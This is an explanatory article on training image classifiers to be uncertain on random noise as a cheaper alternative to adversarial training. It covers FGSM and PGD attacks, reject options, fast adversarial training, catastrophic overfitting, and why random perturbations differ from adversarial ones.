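# Training classifiers to be uncertain on random noise instead of adversarial examples

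## Adversarial examples, confidence and the option to reject an input

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. The alteration is often too small for a person to notice, and the classifier often reports its wrong answer with high confidence. The standard defence, adversarial training, attacks the model repeatedly during training, which multiplies the computation required. A method that needs less computation is to add random noise of the same size as these alterations to the training images and train the classifier to be uncertain on the noisy copies. If that uncertainty carried over to deliberate attacks, a system could refuse to classify any input on which its model was unsure. *Training Ensembles to Detect Adversarial Examples* (Bagnall, Bunescu and Stewart, 2017) came closest to testing this directly, by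 training a group of networks to disagree on noisy images. Most of the other evidence comes from related methods.

Research in this area relies on two small image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cat, truck and airplane.

### From scores to confidence

A neural network classifier computes one number for each class, its score or logit, and picks the class with the highest. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If class $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

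$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

which makes every probability positive and the whole list add up to one.

Suppose a network with the ten CIFAR-10 classes gives "cat" a score of 4.5 and every other class a score of 0. Since $e^{4.5}$ is about 90 and $e^0$ is 1, the scores turn into roughly 91% for cat and 1% for each of the other nine. The network's confidence is the highest of these probabilities, here 0.91. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that takes in the whole list:

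$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

With natural logarithms, the entropy in this example is about 0.50. Entropy is 0 when the network gives one class all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log 10 \approx 2.30$, when each of the ten classes gets 10%.

Higher confidence usually means lower entropy, but two predictions with the same confidence can have different entropies. A network that splits its probability evenly between cat and dog has a confidence of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.69. If it instead gives cat 0.5 and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining nine classes, its confidence is still 0.5 but its entropy is 1.79. A system that rejects inputs can use either measure as its uncertainty score.

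### Norm balls and the standard attacks

An attacker with a free hand could simply replace the cat with a truck, so researchers limit the size of the change. The set of all inputs within a fixed distance of an original input is a norm ball, and its shape depends on how one measures distance. The most common choice for images is the L-infinity ball of radius $\varepsilon$, in which no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$:

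$$B_\varepsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every } i\}$$

On CIFAR-10 the usual radius is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an attacker may change every value by up to 8 levels. The L2 ball instead limits the Euclidean length of the change (the square root of the summed squares). A common L2 radius is 0.5.

These two limits allow quite different changes. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and shifting all of them by 8/255 produces a change with L2 length 1.74, far outside the L2 ball of radius 0.5. Changing a single number by 0.4, or 102 levels, stays inside that L2 ball but is many times larger than the L-infinity limit allows.

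Researchers use small balls because they assume that a small change leaves the true class the same, so a classifier should not change its answer. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, that small balls give a highly limited picture of real attackers. They argue for using them anyway because a model that fails inside a small ball will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too.

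An adversarial example here is an input inside the norm ball of a correctly classified input, chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong. To find one, an attacker changes the image $x$ to raise the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which measures how badly a model with weights $\theta$ does on $x$ when the correct label is $y$. This is the same loss that training lowers by changing the weights.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which does this in one step:

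$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps the direction and discards the size, so every value moves by $\varepsilon$. On CIFAR-10, with a fairly large $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 on rescaled images, one network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images and assigned an average probability of 96.6% to the wrong labels. This high confidence makes such inputs difficult to reject, since the output of an ordinary classifier gives little sign of the error.

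*Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) explains that, for a linear classifier, FGSM finds the exact worst point in the L-infinity ball. For a neural network, FGSM only approximates this point, because the gradient describes the loss only very close to $x$. If the loss curves sharply inside the ball, a single long step can miss the points where the loss is high.

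Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many shorter steps and looks at the gradient again after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

The attack usually starts from a random point in the ball. At each step it computes the gradient at the current point $x^t$ and moves every pixel value by the step size $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any value that is more than $\varepsilon$ from the original back to the edge of the ball. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured from these experiments that other gradient-based attacks would seldom do much better,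 but did not prove it.

### Adversarial training

Mądry and colleagues also gave adversarial training the form in which most later work states it, as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta:\, \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The inner part maximizes the current model's loss over the perturbation $\delta$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to minimize that worst-case loss, averaged over the data. In practice, each training step runs PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights on the perturbed images with their correct labels. The next step then runs PGD against the updated model.

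Researchers score the result by robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly everywhere in the norm ball. Nobody can search a whole ball in thousands of dimensions, so researchers run a set of strong attacks, usually AutoAttack, which combines four, and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. A stronger attack might lower the figure, so *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) treats such measurements as upper bounds.

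Without any defence the results are dismal. Salvatore and colleagues report on an ordinary network that classifies 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0% at radius 8/255. Adversarial training helps a great deal, at a price. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with publication dates from 2018 to 2024. The averages on its three L-infinity tracks were:

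| Dataset and radius | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6% of clean images correctly and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of clean images right. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues had reached about 46% on CIFAR-10 under the attacks of that time. Small networks still do much worse under attack than the most robust model. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% under AutoAttack for a fast form of adversarial training, and the only method in its comparison that did better needed several times as much computation.

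### Rejecting an input

Adversarial training as described so far aims for the right answer on an attacked image, so that a perturbed cat is still classified as "cat". Training can instead aim for the model to report high uncertainty, so that the system around it doesn't use the answer, whichever class ranks first. This only makes sense where something else can take over, such as a human reviewer. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a commercial detector of phishing web pages that passes uncertain inputs to security analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, most of them made by people who cropped, masked or blurred images without computing gradients.

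The system computes an uncertainty score $u(x)$, such as the entropy, and accepts the model's answer only if $u(x) \le \tau$, where the operator sets the threshold $\tau$ in advance. Each input is therefore accepted with the right answer, accepted with a wrong answer, or rejected. The invented figures below show these outcomes for 100 clean images and the same 100 images after an attack, under a loose threshold and a strict one.

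| Inputs | Entropy threshold | Accepted, right | Accepted, wrong | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clean | 1.5 | 88 | 7 | 5 |
| 100 attacked | 1.5 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 clean | 0.8 | 76 | 3 | 21 |
| 100 attacked | 0.8 | 12 | 18 | 70 |

The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the system rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs it rejects. Tightening the threshold raises the detection rate from 40% to 70% and the false alarm rate from 5% to 21%. An attacker wants an undetected error, which is an input that the system accepts and the model gets wrong. There are 40 of these under the loose threshold and 18 under the strict one.

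A detection rate alone does not determine how many attacked images a model accepts and misclassifies. A model could reject 70 of 100 attacked images and then misclassify all of the remaining 30. A high detection rate is also worthless if there are too many false alarms. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) tested two detectors on CIFAR-10 and found that 70% detection came with 40% false alarms, which it counted as a failure in itself.

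Thresholds do not transfer well between models either. According to Salvatore and colleagues, ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often have a confidence of 95% or more, whereas robust ones have 60% to 70% on test images that they classify correctly. A cut-off that suits an ordinary network would therefore reject most of the images that a robust one classifies correctly. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the trade-off over a range of thresholds. They also caution that some applications can refuse adversarial examples but must still classify harmless noisy images correctly. In those applications, a model trained to be uncertain on every noisy image would produce false alarms.

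Making a classifier more accurate does not automatically improve its uncertainty estimates. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared many adversarial training methods as systems with a reject option. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the ranking of inputs by uncertainty worse, so more of the remaining errors had uncertainty below the rejection threshold. Goodfellow and colleagues saw something similar in 2014. Adversarial training cut their MNIST network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but its average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%.

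*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) finds that rejecting adversarial inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly. It notes that the results of most published detectors, if correct, would imply far better robustness than the best robust classifiers of the time had achieved. Its main explanation is that the detectors' inventors had tested them only against fixed attacks.

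### What the attacker knows

Detection rates therefore mean little without a description of the attacker. An oblivious attacker, who does not know about the defence, builds adversarial examples against another, undefended model and submits them to the defended one. They often work, because adversarial examples tend to transfer between models. Carlini and Wagner call this the zero-knowledge case. Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to it as a bare minimum that is no evidence of resistance to stronger attacks.

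A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights, but may query the model and study its outputs, or train a substitute model and attack that.

Sources define "black-box" differently, which affects how to interpret a result. NIST defines a black-box attacker as one who has little beyond the ability to query the model. Bagnall and colleagues use the term for an attacker who has the model's training data and lacks only its parameters. NIST would class that as a gray-box attack, which falls between black-box and white-box.

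An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, including the rejection rule. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box attacks, but a white-box attack need not be adaptive. An attacker who has all of a model's weights may still run standard PGD, which pushes the input towards a wrong class and ignores the entropy. An adaptive attacker searches the perturbation ball for a point that the model misclassifies with uncertainty below the rejection threshold. Carlini and Wagner used such attacks to defeat all ten detection methods they examined. Carlini and colleagues make adaptive attacks central to any serious evaluation, following the security principle that a defence should hold even when its workings are public.

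The option to reject inputs may allow training that takes less compute than adversarial training, which searches for the worst points in the ball so that the model can learn their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues considered using random points from the same ball instead and judged such noise "very inefficient at preventing adversarial examples", but they were thinking of training with the correct label. A model that may reject inputs has a less demanding task on perturbed images, since it only needs to lower its confidence there, and drawing a random point takes almost no compute. Can random points replace adversarial ones when the goal is uncertainty?

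## How a model is trained to be uncertain on random noise

Training a classifier to be uncertain on noise takes only a small change to an ordinary training program. The program still goes through the images in batches, computes a loss on each batch and adjusts the weights to lower it. But part of each batch contains random noise, and on that part the loss is lowest when the classifier is uncertain rather than when it predicts the correct label.

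### One training step

In a batch of 128 labelled images, for example, the program leaves 64 unchanged and adds small uniform noise to the other 64. It draws an independent number between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$ for each pixel value, adds it, and clips the result to the valid range. The network then computes class probabilities for all 128 images.

On the clean images the loss is the usual cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. A correct class with probability 0.99 costs 0.01, and one with probability 0.1 costs 2.30. On the noisy images the program ignores the labels and applies an uncertainty loss $R$, which is low when the probabilities are spread out. It averages each loss over its half of the batch, multiplies the second by a weight $\lambda$, adds the two and takes one gradient step on the weights:

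```
for each batch (x, y):
    split it into a clean half (x1, y1) and a half to perturb, x2
    d    = random values, each uniform between -eps and +eps
    x2   = clip(x2 + d, 0, 1)
    p1   = class probabilities of the network on x1
    p2   = class probabilities of the network on x2
    loss = mean cross_entropy(p1, y1) + lambda * mean R(p2)
    change the weights by one gradient step that lowers loss
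```

Averaged over the data and the noise, the program minimizes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ -\log p_\theta(y \mid x) \; + \; \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\delta} \, R\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x+\delta)\big) \Big]$$

where every entry of $\delta$ is uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$. In adversarial training, a maximum over $\delta$ stands in place of the average, and the correct label in place of the uncertainty loss. The maximum is the expensive part, because it changes with the weights, whereas random noise doesn't depend on the network at all.

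The two terms conflict because a noisy image looks almost the same as the clean one it came from. If the network could not distinguish them, then with $\lambda = 1$ and a target of equal probabilities, it would minimize the loss by averaging the two targets, giving the correct class 55% and each of the other nine classes 5%. With $\lambda = 3$, the correct class would get only 32.5%. To lower the loss further, the network has to detect the noise, so that it stays confident on the clean image and its confidence drops to about 10% on the noisy one.

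### Choosing the uncertainty target

The simplest target is equal probability for each of the $K$ classes. The loss is the cross-entropy against that target:

$$R_{\text{uniform}}(p) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p_i$$

If a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 equally among the others, each of those gets about 0.0011. The first class contributes 0.01 to the sum and the other nine contribute 6.80 each, so the loss is $(0.01 + 9 \times 6.80)/10 \approx 6.12$. The loss is lowest, at $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, when the network gives every class a probability of 10%.

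Another option is an entropy bonus, which subtracts the entropy of the prediction from the loss, so $R_{\text{entropy}}(p) = -H(p)$. Its minimum is at the same point, but it acts differently on a confident network. The table below gives both losses for ten classes when the classes other than the top one share the remaining probability equally. The "push" is the derivative of the loss with respect to the top class's score, and a larger value means training lowers that score faster.

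| Probability of the top class | Uniform-target loss | Push | Entropy-bonus loss | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | −2.30 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2.67 | 0.40 | −1.79 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 4.06 | 0.80 | −0.54 | 0.40 |
| 0.99 | 6.12 | 0.89 | −0.08 | 0.07 |
| 0.9999 | 10.27 | 0.90 | −0.001 | 0.001 |

At 99% confidence, the uniform target gives a gradient about 13 times as large as the entropy bonus does, and at 99.99% the entropy bonus gives almost no gradient. Ordinary networks are often this confident, so an entropy bonus might need a large weight or might need to be added early in training.

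Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, showed that each of the two losses is, up to a constant, a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the prediction $p$ and the uniform distribution $u$. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The uniform target uses $D_{KL}(u \,\|\, p)$ and the entropy bonus uses $D_{KL}(p \,\|\, u)$. The two columns of pushes differ because the divergence is not symmetric.

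Jin and colleagues applied these losses to clean images, without any noise. In that setting the uniform target amounts to label smoothing, a common technique that mixes the correct label with equal probabilities. A network that cannot detect the noise in its training images ends up in the same place, so their results suggest how it would do under attack. The figures are accuracies on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255:

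| Training | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.78% | 0% | 0% |
| Entropy bonus | 94.71% | 37.49% | 5.01% |
| Label smoothing | 95.15% | 46.12% | 6.26% |

Each step covered only a tenth of the radius, so a ten-step attack starting from the original image could barely reach the edge of the norm ball. Jin and colleagues also attacked the two regularized networks with adversarial examples built on an ordinary network. Accuracy fell to 13.26% with the entropy bonus and 10.2% with label smoothing, well below the figures for the direct 10-step attack. An attacker who can compute gradients through the network should do better than one who cannot, so the result suggests that the gradients near the clean images had become misleading. Most of the apparent robustness was therefore an artefact of a weak attack. However, these accuracies were measured without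 a reject option and do not show how uncertain the networks were on the images they got wrong.

The same losses were more useful when combined with adversarial training. Adding an entropy bonus raised accuracy under 40-step PGD from 43.03% to 45.95% at radius 8/255 and from 10.26% to 19.56% at 16/255. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training also combines the two ideas, by lowering the target confidence on real adversarial examples.

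Unlike a single network, an ensemble can be trained so that its members disagree. Bagnall and colleagues did this by penalizing the overlap between the members' probabilities on noisy images. The overlap is close to 1 when two members confidently choose the same class, 0.1 when both give all ten classes equal probability, and close to 0 when they confidently choose different classes. The penalty therefore favours members that confidently disagree over members that are all unsure.

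Models that predict a number rather than a class need a different target. They output a probability distribution over possible values, and they can be trained to make this distribution wide on noisy inputs.

### Noise contrastive priors

Hafner, Tran and colleagues (2018) worked out this last version in detail in *Noise Contrastive Priors for Functional Uncertainty*. They wanted models that recognize when an input is unlike their training data, mainly for active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to have labelled next. Such a program has to separate epistemic uncertainty from aleatoric noise. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric noise is randomness in the process itself, such as the unpredictable part of a flight's delay, and more data does not reduce it. Labels are therefore most useful where epistemic uncertainty is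 high and aleatoric noise is low.

A Bayesian neural network represents missing knowledge with a probability distribution over its weights. The designer has to choose a starting distribution, the prior, and it's hard to know what a given prior over weights implies for predictions on unfamiliar inputs. A noise contrastive prior states the assumption in terms of inputs and outputs instead. Its input part takes a training input $x$ and adds normally distributed noise to get $\tilde{x}$. Its output part is a wide normal distribution, which Hafner and colleagues centred on the true value $y$. For a network with ordinary weights, the loss is

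$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}\Big[ D_{KL}\big( p_{\text{prior}}(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}) \big) \Big]$$

This has the same form as the general objective, with $\gamma$ in place of $\lambda$. If the model predicts classes and the output prior gives them all equal probability, the second term is the uniform-target loss minus the constant $\ln K$.

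The idea was tried on two kinds of model. The first was a Bayesian network in which only the weights that produce the predicted mean had a distribution. The new term widened the resulting spread in that mean, while a separate output estimated the aleatoric noise. The second was an ordinary network with an extra output for the probability that an input lies outside the training data. It was trained to treat every clean input as inside and every noisy one as outside.

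The first test was a toy problem with one input and one output, where the data followed a rising sine wave and labels were available only within two bands of the input range. Each model started with 10 labels, received one more every 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), and was tested on unseen points. Over 20 runs, the test error of both models with the noise term fell as labels were added. A Bayesian network without the noise term and an ordinary network both overfitted early and chose less informative points.

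The second test used records of 700,000 flights, each with eight input variables, to predict delays in minutes. The 100,000 test flights took place later than the training flights, so the two sets differed slightly. The models again began with 10 labels and received 10 more every 50 epochs. The Bayesian network with the noise term fitted the labelled flights about as well as the one without it, but it predicted the test flights better and had the lowest error of the four models.

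The type and variance of the noise mattered little for the Bayesian network. Hafner and colleagues tried normal and uniform noise with variances from 0.1 to 1.0, and the noise term reduced the network's prediction error in every case. The network with the extra output was more sensitive, since smaller noise improved its predicted distributions but worsened its point predictions.

The noise term no longer helped when the models trained on all 700,000 flights. The Bayesian network had a root mean squared error of 24.71 minutes with the term and 24.59 without it, and the quality of its predicted distributions was the same. Hafner and colleagues note that uncertainty estimates are unnecessary when plenty of training data resembles the test data.

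Hafner and colleagues reasoned that nobody can sample every unfamiliar input, but that high uncertainty just outside the training data might spread to everything further out. Their results on the toy problem support this. They did not have attackers in mind. An adversarial example lies no further from a real image than the noisy training copies do, so for the method to work as a defence, uncertainty would have to spread from typical points in the norm ball to rare points in the same ball. They tested neither classification nor attacks, and left image classification to future work.

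### Counting gradient passes

The gradient pass, one forward and one backward run through the network for a single image, is a convenient unit for comparing how much computation these methods need. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) uses this unit and counts drawing noise as requiring no computation.

Every training image needs one pass for the weight update. FGSM adds one pass to compute the perturbation, and PGD adds one for each of its steps, so an image attacked with 40-step PGD takes 41 passes. If half of the batch is attacked this way and the other half stays clean, the average is $(41 + 1)/2 = 21$ passes per image.

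| Perturbation | Passes per image, half of the batch perturbed | Passes per image, whole batch perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1.5 | 2 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.5 | 8 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 6 | 11 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 21 | 41 |

Adversarial training on MNIST usually uses the 40-step attack. On CIFAR-10, where each pass takes longer, 7 or 10 steps are more common, so training on noise instead saves fewer passes.

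Noise training can also take two passes per original image, as many as FGSM on the whole batch, if the program keeps every clean image and adds a noisy copy of each. An ensemble multiplies this by the number of networks. Bagnall and colleagues used noisy copies and five networks, or about ten passes per training image, although their networks were small.

Measured times agree fairly well with these counts. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 on a single graphics card. One epoch took 105 seconds with 7-step PGD and 25 seconds with one gradient step, a ratio of 4.1, close to the ratio of 4 expected from the table. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network and training schedule. On CIFAR-10, PGD training took 6,954 seconds, 3.5 times as long as plain FGSM training, which took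 1,996 seconds.

### Adversarial training with one gradient step

Single-step training thus comes closest to noise training in the compute it needs. For years it had a poor reputation, because networks trained on FGSM examples resisted FGSM but not PGD. Wong and colleagues found that they could fix this with a small change: they first move each image to a random point in the norm ball, then take one gradient step and clip the result back into the ball. The random start is the same small uniform noise that uncertainty training uses, and the gradient step adds one pass.

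The table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10 under a 50-step PGD attack with 10 restarts, at radius 8/255:

| Starting point | Step size | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 8/255 | 0.00% |
| Random point in the ball | 8/255 | 44.01% |
| Random point in the ball | 10/255 | 46.06% |
| Random point in the ball | 16/255 | 0.00% |

Training with 7-step PGD reached 50.69% accuracy under PGD in 69 minutes, while the best single-step run took 12 minutes. A "free" variant of adversarial training needs only one backward pass per update because it uses the same pass to update both the weights and the perturbation. However, it needs more epochs, and it took 17 minutes to reach 45% accuracy under PGD, compared with 6 minutes for training with a random start.

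The zeros in the table come from a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. Partway through training, accuracy under PGD suddenly collapses, while accuracy under the single-step attack stays high. The loss surface around each image has become so sharply curved that one long step no longer produces an adversarial example, so the network stops learning to resist real attacks.

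*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* tracked one such collapse by saving the weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive checkpoints, accuracy under 10-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean images rose from 73% to 80%. The direction of the single-step attack had been similar to that of PGD but became unrelated to it. Robustness measured with a weak 3-step attack rose to 86%. Somebody monitoring only the training loss, clean accuracy or robustness to a weak attack would have missed the collapse.

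A random start makes the failure rarer but does not prevent it. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that it delayed the collapse from about the 20th epoch to the 70th. Larger radii also bring it back, as the accuracies that de Jorge and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 under strong PGD show:

| Training method | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
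| FGSM | 56.33% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FGSM with a random start | 54.87% | 46.08% | 0% | 0% |
| N-FGSM | 56.62% | 48.12% | 41.56% | 27.67% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 58.85% | 51.33% | 45.02% | 32.22% |

N-FGSM, the paper's own method, draws noise from a range twice as wide as the radius, takes a full FGSM step from the noisy image and does not clip the result back into the ball. It uses two passes, the same as FGSM, and avoided the collapse at every radius in the table.

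It is less clear why noise helps. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributed the benefit of a random start to shorter perturbations, because a linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over short distances. For CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255, the typical L2 length is 1.74 for plain FGSM and 1.54 with a random start. But N-FGSM perturbations are typically longer, at 2.66, and are the most stable of the three, so shortness cannot be the whole explanation. De Jorge and colleagues suggest instead that strong noise keeps the loss surface smooth. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* proposed enforcing this smoothness directly with an extra loss term, but this roughly triples the computation needed for FGSM training.

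There is also some dispute over whether single-step training gives real robustness. *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and Eskofier, 2020) reported that networks trained with a random start often resisted gradient-based attacks by masking their gradients, but had no robustness against gradient-free attacks. Wong and colleagues, however, used exact verification on small MNIST networks to prove that the single-step network classified every point within radius 0.1 correctly for 96.8% of test images, compared with 96.7% for the PGD network. Pan and Yao's results suggest that the robustness is real but unreliable. Under AutoAttack, which includes a gradient-free attack, networks trained with a random start averaged 43.09% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 5.33 points over three runs.

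*SORA* (2026) sorts existing remedies for catastrophic overfitting by strategy, including added randomness, step sizes that adapt during training, and regularization. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the failure to a backdoor, where a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern. Noise training could fail in a similar way, because a network can satisfy the uncertainty loss just by learning to recognize uniform noise, whatever it does on adversarial examples.

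*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* keeps a running average of the weights, which drifts much more slowly than the weights, and resets the weights to that average when accuracy under PGD on a validation set drops by more than 8 points. Half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard and none of four collapsed with it, though four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate. A run took 1.05 hours, compared with 0.7 to 0.8 for the strongest two-pass methods and about 2 for PGD training.

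Compared with single-step methods, noise saves only the pass that computes the gradient step. That pass is a third of the computation if training perturbs half of each batch, and half of the computation if it perturbs the whole batch. In Pan and Yao's setting, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 took about 33 minutes and PGD training took 116, so training with one pass per image should take about 17. Noise would therefore save more than an hour and a half over PGD and about a quarter of an hour over FGSM.

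## How random perturbations differ from adversarial ones

Training on random noise skips the gradient pass that shows an attacker which way to change each pixel. Without that information, the effects of changing different pixels mostly cancel out. This reduction in the total effect is easiest to calculate for a classifier with a linear score.

### The shift in a linear score

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and picks a class by the sign of the total:

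$$s(x) = w \cdot x + b = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i x_i + b$$

A perturbation $\delta$ shifts this score by $w \cdot \delta$. An attacker who may change each value by at most $\varepsilon$ uses the full $\varepsilon$ everywhere, each time with the sign that pushes the score the wrong way. All the terms then add up, and the total shift is

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{d} |w_i| = \varepsilon \|w\|_1$$

With small uniform noise, each $\delta_i$ has a mean of zero and a variance of $\varepsilon^2/3$. The values are independent, so the variances of the terms add up. The shift therefore has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

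$$\frac{\varepsilon \|w\|_2}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The worst shift is $\sqrt{3}\,\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ times this standard deviation. If all the weights have the same size, the ratio is $\sqrt{3d}$, and for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is $\sqrt{9216} = 96$. A sum of so many independent terms is approximately normal, so the chance that random noise produces at least a tenth of the worst shift is less than one in $10^{20}$.

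The ratio is smaller when the weights are uneven. It is about 77 if they follow a normal distribution, and only 1.7 if the classifier uses a single pixel, because noise on one pixel is often close to the worst case. The gap therefore comes from adding up many small effects.

Goodfellow and colleagues called such noise inefficient for the same reason. Its expected dot product with any fixed vector is zero, so in many cases it has essentially no effect, and in many others it makes the image easier to classify.

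Training on noisy inputs with their correct labels teaches the network very little if the noise leaves its score unchanged. An uncertainty loss still gives a strong training signal, but only at the sampled noisy inputs.

### Where the noise lands

For a CIFAR-10 image and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the squared L2 length of the noise is a sum of 3,072 terms that average $\varepsilon^2/3$, so the typical length is $\sqrt{3072/3} \times 0.03 = 0.96$. The random variation in the terms almost averages out. About 99% of samples have a length between 0.94 and 0.98, so the noisy copies of an image lie in a thin shell around it.

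The table compares this noise with an FGSM perturbation and with noise that randomly moves every value up or down by exactly 0.03. The last column gives the typical shift of a linear score with equal-sized weights, as a share of the worst possible shift.

| Perturbation | Largest pixel change | L2 length | Typical score shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small uniform noise | 0.02999 | 0.96 | 1.0% |
| Random signs | 0.03 | 1.66 | 1.8% |
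| FGSM | 0.03 | 1.66 | 100% |

The random-sign noise has the same length as the FGSM perturbation but hardly any effect, so the difference lies in its direction. In 3,072 dimensions, a random direction is typically within about a degree of perpendicular to any given one. Drawing more samples would not help much, since practically all of them would also miss the directions that strongly affect the classifier's output.

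### The square root of the dimension

Several theorems express the gap as a ratio between the random noise that a classifier tolerates and the smallest perturbation that fools it. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, considered noise with a fixed L2 length and a random direction. They defined the tolerated noise as the greatest length at which at most a share $q$ of the samples changes the classifier's answer. For a linear classifier and any $q$ below 1/12, they proved that

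$$\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{2\ln(2/q)}} \;\le\; \frac{\text{tolerated noise}}{\text{smallest adversarial change}} \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{1-12q}}$$

For CIFAR-10 images and a failure rate of 1%, the ratio must lie between 17 and 59.

They also measured it on support vector machines, a simple kind of classifier, that separated two classes of images scaled to length 1. The failure rate was again 1%:

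| Task | Classifier | Smallest adversarial change | Tolerated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Linear | 0.08 | 0.97 |
| MNIST, 4 or 5 | Cubic | 0.24 | 2.51 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | Linear | 0.04 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10, airplane or automobile | Cubic | 0.04 | 0.89 |

The measured ratios for the linear classifiers closely match the calculation for a linear score. At a failure rate of 1%, the calculation gives $\sqrt{d}/2.33$, which is 12.0 for MNIST and 23.8 for CIFAR-10, and the measured ratios are about 12 and 23.5. The linear MNIST classifier tolerated noise of length 0.97, even though the nearest image of the other digit was only 0.72 away on average.

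Noise from the L-infinity ball is closer to what uncertainty training uses. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) proved in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* that, for this noise and a linear classifier with weight vector $w$, the ratio of the random-noise radius to the adversarial radius is $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$, up to constants that depend on the failure rate. If $w$ points in a random direction, this ratio approaches $0.80\sqrt{d}$ as the input dimension $d$ grows. The result extends to neural networks if the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, is nearly flat near the image, with the gradient at the nearest point of the boundary replacing $w$.

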